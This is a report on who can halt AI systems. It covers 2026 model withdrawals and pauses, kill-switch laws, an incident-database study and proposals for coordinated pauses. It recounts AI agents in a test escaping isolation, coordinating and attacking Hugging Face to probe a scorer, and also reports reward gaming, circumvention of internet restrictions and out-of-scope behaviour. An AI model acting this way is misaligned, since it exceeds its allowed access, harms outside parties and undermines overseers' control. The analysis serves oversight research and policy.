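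This complicates the earlier calculations, in which a halt can be worthwhile even if 99 in 100 are unnecessary, because people who live through the 99 may stop cooperating before the hundredth. Toyota's cord suggests a way around this, since an early warning that causes almost no disruption can be used often without discrediting the full stop.

### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to intervene. When a system has both properties, people on the spot need to use their judgement to handle surprises, but the speed of events also requires them to follow a central plan without question.

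Safeguards can add complexity. In 1966 a piece of metal came loose in the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The piece was part of a safety feature added late in the design.

Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other Berkeley researchers studied organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seemed to do much better than Perrow's theory would suggest. They found that these organisations trained constantly, used overlapping checks, and in an emergency passed authority from the most senior person to whoever knew most about the problem. In their view, such organisations can run hazardous operations with very few serious failures.

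Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He expected the record to favour the optimists, but found enough serious near misses to side with Perrow.

The dispute is hard to settle. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents happen, so even a long period without them can't refute it. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records. US airlines went almost sixteen years without a major crash before a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, a record both sides could cite as support. Crews continued most unstable approaches during those years, so the industry's safety can't have depended on reliable halt decisions alone. Good aircraft, long runways and other safeguards compensated for many of the halts that crews didn't make.

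Aircraft carriers may also be less tightly coupled than they seem, because a pilot can usually abort a landing and try again. If an activity can pause safely at any moment, people have time to share what they know and correct each other. If it can't, the organisation must rely much more on automatic shutdown systems and prepare for the possibility that they fail. Perez agrees with Perrow about complex, tightly coupled systems, and wants the law to require backup ways of stopping them and plans for containing the damage if a stop fails.

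| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip | People notice the danger late or ignore the limit | Strong for reactors, though common-cause errors remain; disputed for stock markets |
| Permission that expires | Nobody decides in time | Moderate: long use in engineering, but little testing on groups |
| Authority for the nearest person | The order waits for a superior | Mixed: long use at Toyota, but no clear benefit to patients in the hospital trial |
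| Sequenced or coordinated shutdown | The halt itself causes harm | Strong: it follows from how the systems work, and accidents confirm it |
| Training to challenge superiors | A junior person's warning goes unheeded | Moderate for attitudes and behaviour, weak for accidents |
| Protection for good-faith stops | People fear punishment | Weak: plausible, but mostly supported by individual cases |
| Assigned dissent | The group keeps its first impression | Moderate: experiments favour genuine dissent |
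| Crisis checklist | People omit known steps | Strong in simulation, uncertain in real emergencies |
| Unannounced drill | The organisation overestimates its readiness | Good for measuring performance, weak for improving it |

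## Who has halted AI systems so far, and on what authority?

Reactor operators and refinery workers have written rules on who may order a shutdown. AI companies and governments have mostly had to decide this case by case, and nearly all the important cases date from 2026. The table lists the main ones, including delays to a model's training or release and withdrawals of models already in use. Much of the information comes from the companies' own statements, which seldom include internal objections.

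| Halt (2026) | Who decided | Evidence | Timing | Who objected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: rollback of training for Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The model was gaming its training rewards | During training | None disclosed | Anthropic finished the model and revealed the delay in August |
| 12 June: withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | A way around the safeguards | Three days after public release, reportedly with 90 minutes' notice | Anthropic | Full return on 1 July |
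| June to July: delay of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Cybersecurity concerns | Before full release | OpenAI | Release in July |
| July: intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | Attack ran 11–13 July; OpenAI traced it on 20 July | None disclosed | Hugging Face blocked the attack, and OpenAI later contained its agents |
| 7 August: some internal work on Astra | OpenAI | Tests could not rule out critical cyberattack ability | During development | None disclosed | Development continued under tighter controls |
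| August: some training of OpenAI's latest models | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Weeks after the attack | None disclosed | Two-week pause; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| September: work with OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | An agent got around internet restrictions | Within five days | None disclosed | To resume once OpenAI trusted its added safeguards |
| Reported 28 September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Before release | None disclosed | OpenAI shelved the October release |
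| 30 November: training of the next Claude model | Anthropic | No incident; a higher safety standard | Before training | None disclosed | Training to start in January at the earliest |

### The American directive of 12 June

In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 went to the public on 9 June with filters that redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Perez recounts that three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to do it.

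The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and open process set out in law. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

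Outsiders can't tell whether this was a false halt, because the government has published neither the directive nor any specific finding about national security. The episode suggests that a company can take a model offline within hours when someone with authority insists. An executive order signed a week earlier had discussed the risks of advanced AI without specifying who could order a halt, and the Commerce Department improvised by using export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners. American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

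OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in the same weeks, also under protest. In that case, the government could rely only on voluntary agreements under which companies let officials test models early.

### Nine days to trace an attack

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. The test involved about 1,200 agents, AI systems that use software tools to complete multi-step tasks. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

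In its first account, summarised in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), OpenAI said two models had broken in and obtained the test's solutions. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked.

Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing its source. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them.

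Hugging Face could defend only its own systems. OpenAI controlled the agents but didn't know they were attacking anyone. The evidence reached the people who could switch the agents off about nine days after the attack began. A better decision rule at OpenAI would not have shortened that delay, because nobody there knew a decision was needed.

### Pauses the companies chose

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected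 customers, with limits on its cyber abilities.

OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are adequate.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also attributes the pause to an internal model that gained unauthorised internet access. *OpenAI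 Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked it to earlier incidents.

A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

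On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* (2026). It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also disclosed two earlier delays that it had not made public at the time: the February rollback of Mythos Preview and an April freeze on its reinforcement-learning environments.

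On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

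According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, the company may extend the delay if the work isn't finished by January, but smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also held back some launches and delayed full internal use of an advanced model. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones.

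These pauses are good evidence that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, will sometimes accept a delay voluntarily. They are weaker evidence about urgent halts. The companies usually had days or weeks to decide, the halts were reversible, and several stopped only part of the work. We can't calculate a success rate from these pauses, because companies seldom announce the halts they considered and rejected.

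### A board that could not sustain its decision

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in November 2023. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no vote on it. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of those four directors lost their seats.

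The board's decision to dismiss Altman did not halt an AI system. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the directors had acted within their powers and had dismissed him because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. But the episode shows that a formal power may achieve little if the people affected by a decision refuse to accept it. The directors needed only four votes to dismiss Altman, but they also needed the company's staff to keep working for them afterwards.

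A board that ordered a costly halt to AI development could meet similar resistance from staff and investors. It might fare better if it could show employees a specific danger. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers already support the general idea. In July 2026, they publicly called for an international capacity to slow AI development.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem when much of it is legal and institutional. He asks four questions about any stop, and gives each a technical name:

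- What can people interrupt, how fast, and with what side effects? (technical affordances)
- Who may order the stop, and over whose objection? (interruption authority)
- What evidence is enough to justify it? (epistemic triggers)
- Whose knowledge counts in making or challenging the decision? (epistemic standing)

In the June dispute, Anthropic clearly could cut off access, but it and the government disagreed about whether a known bypass was enough evidence to do so and whose assessment of the model should prevail. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had undisputed authority over its agents but did not know enough to use it.

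With AI agents, it can be hard to say what people can interrupt. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model itself, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips beneath them and the power supply. If a developer stops the model from producing output, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If a business shuts down the program, another copy can start elsewhere. No intervention at these six places recalls a message or payment already sent.

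In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the problem, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

### What stopped the AI in 1,213 harmful incidents?

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He started with 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved disagreements using rules he had fixed in advance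 and decided some of the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

| What happened | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| No stop: nobody used an available one | 340 | 28% |
| No stop: nobody had the necessary legal authority | 506 | 42% |
| No stop: the necessary technology was missing | 126 | 10% |
| A company or other private organisation stopped it | 76 | 6% |
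| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 | 5% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 3% |
| A technical safeguard stopped it automatically | 32 | 3% |

In about 80% of the incidents, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Perez doesn't count a system as stopped if people acted only after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts the robot as not stopped.

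Institutions made most of the successful stops. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist output, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Perez's figures imply that someone had a usable way to stop the system in 580 incidents and used it in 238 (41%). That rate is far higher than the 3% of unstable approaches that pilots abort, but the comparison is loose because the database collects cases that went wrong.

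Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was a legal one in 92% of cases involving economic harm, such as fraud, but in only 20% of cases involving physical harm and 14% of cases involving agents. In the latter two groups, people usually lacked a technical means of stopping the system, so giving an official more authority would not have been enough.

More autonomous systems were stopped more often. The share stopped was 18% for systems that weren't agents, 23% for those that assisted a human decision, and 32% for agents. But the database contained only 120 incidents involving agents, two-thirds of which caused physical harm. Of the 30 agents for which the technical means of stopping was missing, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. The finding is therefore weak evidence about systems like those that attacked Hugging Face. Only two incidents in the whole database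 appeared to involve a system resisting a stop.

Using language models to classify incidents adds uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed about what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents. But most incidents had no stop, and Perez's statistics imply that coders choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible 60% of the time, compared with about 41% by chance.

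The models can also agree on a wrong classification for the same underlying reason. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, choosing difficult or high-stakes ones, and reclassified five. This sample can't give an error rate for the whole set, but it shows that the models' errors weren't fully independent.

The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop looks fairly robust, since resolving the disputed cases differently would raise it to about 86%. The split between legal and technical gaps is less secure. Perez classed harms such as deepfakes as legal gaps because nobody had a duty to remove them, but he acknowledges that no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand. Giving that limitation more weight would make many of these gaps technical. The database also tends to omit dangers that people stopped quietly, so it can't show what share of all dangerous AI systems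 go unstopped.

### Who may order a halt now?

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement about stopping AI in only seven. Three of the seven apply to systems already in operation: the European Union's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. None of the company policies he reviewed, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, provides for halting a model already running. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

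| Law or proposal | Who could order a halt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities for high-risk systems; the European Commission for general-purpose models | Law, with the main duties for high-risk systems postponed |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Law |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | State agencies, after a serious incident | Law since March 2026 |
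| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | The secretary of homeland security | Bill, referred to a House subcommittee |
| California's order of 18 September | Nobody yet | Experts have recommended a shutdown power |
| White House accord | Nobody | Voluntary, with milestones in December and January |

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to provide a stop button or a similar procedure. A business using such a system must assign people who can use the button, and must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can operate the button. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use.

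The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028.

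In Korea, the head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the company has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law is clearer, since it requires developers to respond to a serious incident and lets state agencies order a suspension or recall. Chinese regulators can also suspend AI services, under rules designed mainly to control information.

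NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports that President Trump says the US government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. The June directive suggests that officials can do a lot with existing powers, but no federal AI law specifies when they may halt a running system.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would fill that gap. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would cover systems developed using more than $100 million of computing, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Grounds for an order would include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes at least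 ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

The secretary could first order the company to limit access or disable one capability, then order a full shutdown if necessary. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

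Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law to stop cyber intrusions immediately. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, because until 20 July officials would not have known which company to give an order to. The bill might also miss some dangerous models, because it covers only systems that outside users can already reach, and one of the models OpenAI first named was unreleased. Thierer also fears that companies would do the required minimum and stop competing on safety.

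False halts could also cause harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses that had built their work around a model could be disrupted overnight if it became unavailable. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

Two related bills followed in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the government's standards agency to develop guidelines for controlling agents. A House member also introduced an AI Emergency Button Act, after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name on 16 September. The Kill Switch Act was still in a House subcommittee when Perez wrote in early October. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

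California Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September sped up two new laws on independent AI auditing and gave officials and four outside experts until 16 November to recommend further changes, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order didn't require companies to install a kill switch, though some headlines suggested it did. The experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, have between them worked in technology companies, government and universities.

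A California proposal would let state officials order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before any court reviewed it, so the model would stay off during a legal dispute unless a judge suspended the order at the company's request. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

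CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power to halt releases as a backstop for when companies refuse to act. Large developers would also have to show that they could shut down their models, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Earlier reporting would be especially useful in a case like Hugging Face's, but only if the developer had noticed the incident.

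The experts also want the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of this is law yet. Legislators were due back on 7 December and could introduce bills then, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them.

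On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. Perez notes that the accord contains no provision for stopping an AI system.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees reviewing their compliance by then. An auditor might notice a danger before the company does, but under the accord neither the auditor nor the government can order the company to stop.

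## What would rival companies and states need in order to halt AI development together?

In nearly every AI halt of 2026, one company or government acted alone. A company that stops alone bears all the losses while its rivals catch up, and the danger remains if they go on building similar systems. A joint halt would address both problems, but no authority over all the rival companies and states can order one. They would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, stop at about the same time, and check whether the others had stopped.

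### Emergency halts, pauses and moratoriums

| | Emergency halt | Pause | Lasting moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible cause | AI agents are attacking computers through several firms' services | Tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon | Governments conclude that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely |
| Who must agree | The developer, the cloud providers and anyone else running copies | Every developer with a similar model, or an auditor or regulator with power over them | The United States and China at first, then every country with many advanced chips |
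| What must stop | Particular running systems | Training and release of similar models | All training above a set scale, and some research |
| How long it lasts | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Years |
| How long agreement could take | Hours, if the parties settled the procedure beforehand | Days under an existing agreement, months without one | Years, or perhaps months after a disaster |

The times in the last row are rough guesses, because rivals have never jointly halted AI development. Nuclear history gives some idea of what to expect. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. The three countries signed a partial ban in 1963. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention on reporting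 nuclear accidents, but it required them only to warn one another, not to shut anything down.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published a plan for a joint pause in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
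2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The original developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety standard, which could be stricter than the test it failed.

During the pause, developers would also delay releases, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. They can't restrict access to a model once its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, so participants would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models.

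The plan has four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the developers comply.

| Version | Why developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
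| Legal requirement | The law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing a stopgap, because a single developer that carries on could cause severe harm. A contract to pause is stronger, but a company might break it and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising for the near term and think the law should eventually require pauses.

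With a mutual auditor, developers would agree on the rules in advance, and one failed test would trigger the pause without needing a unanimous decision during a crisis. But Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail, and which other models count as similar to the one that failed. If one company's coding model proved alarmingly good at cyberattacks, its rivals could spend weeks arguing that theirs were different.

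Companies could also misuse the scheme. With several auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test that stopped everyone, and a leading developer might trigger a pause to protect its lead. Developers could train models to pass the tests without making them safer. They could also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then advance suddenly when it ended.

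### MIRI's off switch and draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prepare for a much broader halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher call for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and use. They also want governments to use it to impose a halt, but someone less worried about extinction could support building the switch only as a precaution.

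The plan, like the institute's technical requirements for a halt, relies on tracking and monitoring specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments would move existing chips into registered data centres, watch chip factories and protect model weights from theft. If they started this work only in an emergency, they could order a halt but wouldn't know where to enforce it.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty times the limit. People could keep using safe existing models.

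A fixed limit on computing becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years developers could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what now takes 3.2 × 10²⁵. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to enforce. This ban would be more intrusive than the computing limit and much harder to police, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre. MIRI thinks the agreement could work technically but acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will.

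### Preparing to act after a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree to strong international limits under present conditions. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, they argue that the United States has little reason to bind its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or a loss of control over an AI system, makes inaction too damaging.

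The proposal is to do the slow work before a crisis. Governments would draft treaties that they could adopt quickly, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They would give their AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and advise, formal powers to respond to a crisis. They would also set the conditions that trigger emergency decision-making and make whoever uses those powers democratically accountable. Engineers would develop ways to shut down models, and officials would set up back channels between rival governments.

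When a trigger was met, a government could act at once instead of arguing about who was in charge. Diplomats could then offer other countries a prepared agreement while they were still focused on the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues base this on earlier crises in finance, cybersecurity and public health, where countries responded best when they could build on existing institutions.

The obvious weakness is that the public crisis may come too late for a halt to help. Wilkinson and colleagues recognise that crises often produce bad rules, and they don't claim that a crisis is desirable. Their triggers would be more useful if they included near misses, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, as well as disasters.

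### When does it pay to stop?

Critics of a joint halt often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether this description holds depends on how bad each state thinks losing control of superintelligence would be.

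In their model, two states each choose to race or to stop and focus on safety. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which does harm *C* to both states. Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%, assuming fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to win.

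The table gives one state's expected payoff for three values of *C*, calculated from their formula.

| What the two states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, the rival stops | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| This state stops, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 4, stopping is better only if the rival also stops. When *C* is 10, stopping is better whatever the rival does. The first case changes to the second when *C* is about 1.6, and the second to the third when *C* is about 8.9.

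Those values are far apart because stopping alone achieves little. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to zero if both states stop, but only to about 12% if one stops and the other races, because the racing state will probably win.

Within that range, a state's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. Stopping is worthwhile if the state thinks the rival is at least 31% likely to stop too when *C* is 4, or at least 79% likely when *C* is 2. Verification could therefore make a halt possible without changing what either government wants.

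Suppose instead that one state is ahead and would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice. Both states then race if *C* is below 2.8, and both stop if it is above 4.3. Between those values, either outcome is stable. If the leader would win 88% of the time, it stops when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, but the other state races, hoping to overtake it. Stopping becomes more attractive if the loser still shares in the benefits or if neither side is sure what it would take to win.

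In the model, two states that stop can still develop superintelligence later, with no risk, and each has an even chance of getting there first. This assumption makes halting more attractive, and it fits slow, careful development better than a permanent ban. If neither state ever got the technology, and both valued that outcome at 0, stopping alongside a rival would be worthwhile only when *C* was above about 5.7.

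Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, polls and new government institutes as signs that people are taking the risk more seriously. But this evidence doesn't show what value of *C* American or Chinese leaders would use, and leaders may care more about the next election than about their country's long-term interest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model is more useful for working out what governments would have to believe in order to stop than for predicting that they will.

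### Katja Grace's case for optimism

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace challenged the assumption that coordination is hopeless. She pointed out that people have held back many valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and some medical research. Countries have mostly avoided human cloning and the genetic engineering of babies without a world government forcing them to. She also argued that if winning the AI race would probably kill the winner, rivals who understand this have a self-interested reason to slow down.

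In one encouraging example from 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, they complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the next year. But the biologists had little money at stake and expected to resume soon. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and their governments regard AI as a source of military power. Grace's examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely in AI development.

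**Competition law** is a practical obstacle because the US and EU restrict agreements between rivals that reduce competition. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make pausing commitments independently, or let an auditor relay warnings between them so that they don't discuss plans with each other. Either approach would be legally safer, but companies that can't talk have less reason to trust one another. Governments could also grant an exemption. Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for one "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

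Investors might also punish a company that paused. Alaga and Schuett reply that if all the leading developers paused together, investors would have few better places to put their money. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning it publicised its six-week training delay, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approved, and the delay was short.

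### How would anyone know that the others had stopped?

Outsiders can't confirm even Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company did mention a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. That makes the delay more believable, but a rival wouldn't learn from it in time whether training had restarted.

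A better check is to put outsiders inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank. thezvi's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

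States have even more to hide than companies, so they may find it easier to let inspectors count chips and measure a data centre's activity than examine a model. These checks could reveal a large training run without exposing the model's weights, but they would be less useful for detecting research or a small run that uses better methods. It can also be hard to tell whether chips are training a new model or serving customers.

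Testers also need to know that the model they checked is the one in use. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators tested was not the version OpenAI released. One solution is to have the cloud provider compare a hash of the model in use with a hash of the tested model. A hash is a short code that changes if the model's weights change.

The time available determines how much rivals can check each other's compliance. In an emergency halt, they may have to stop before they know whether anyone else has. Inspectors can observe a six-week pause only if they are already in place when it starts. A moratorium leaves time to build an inspection system, but cheating in its early months could be hard to detect.

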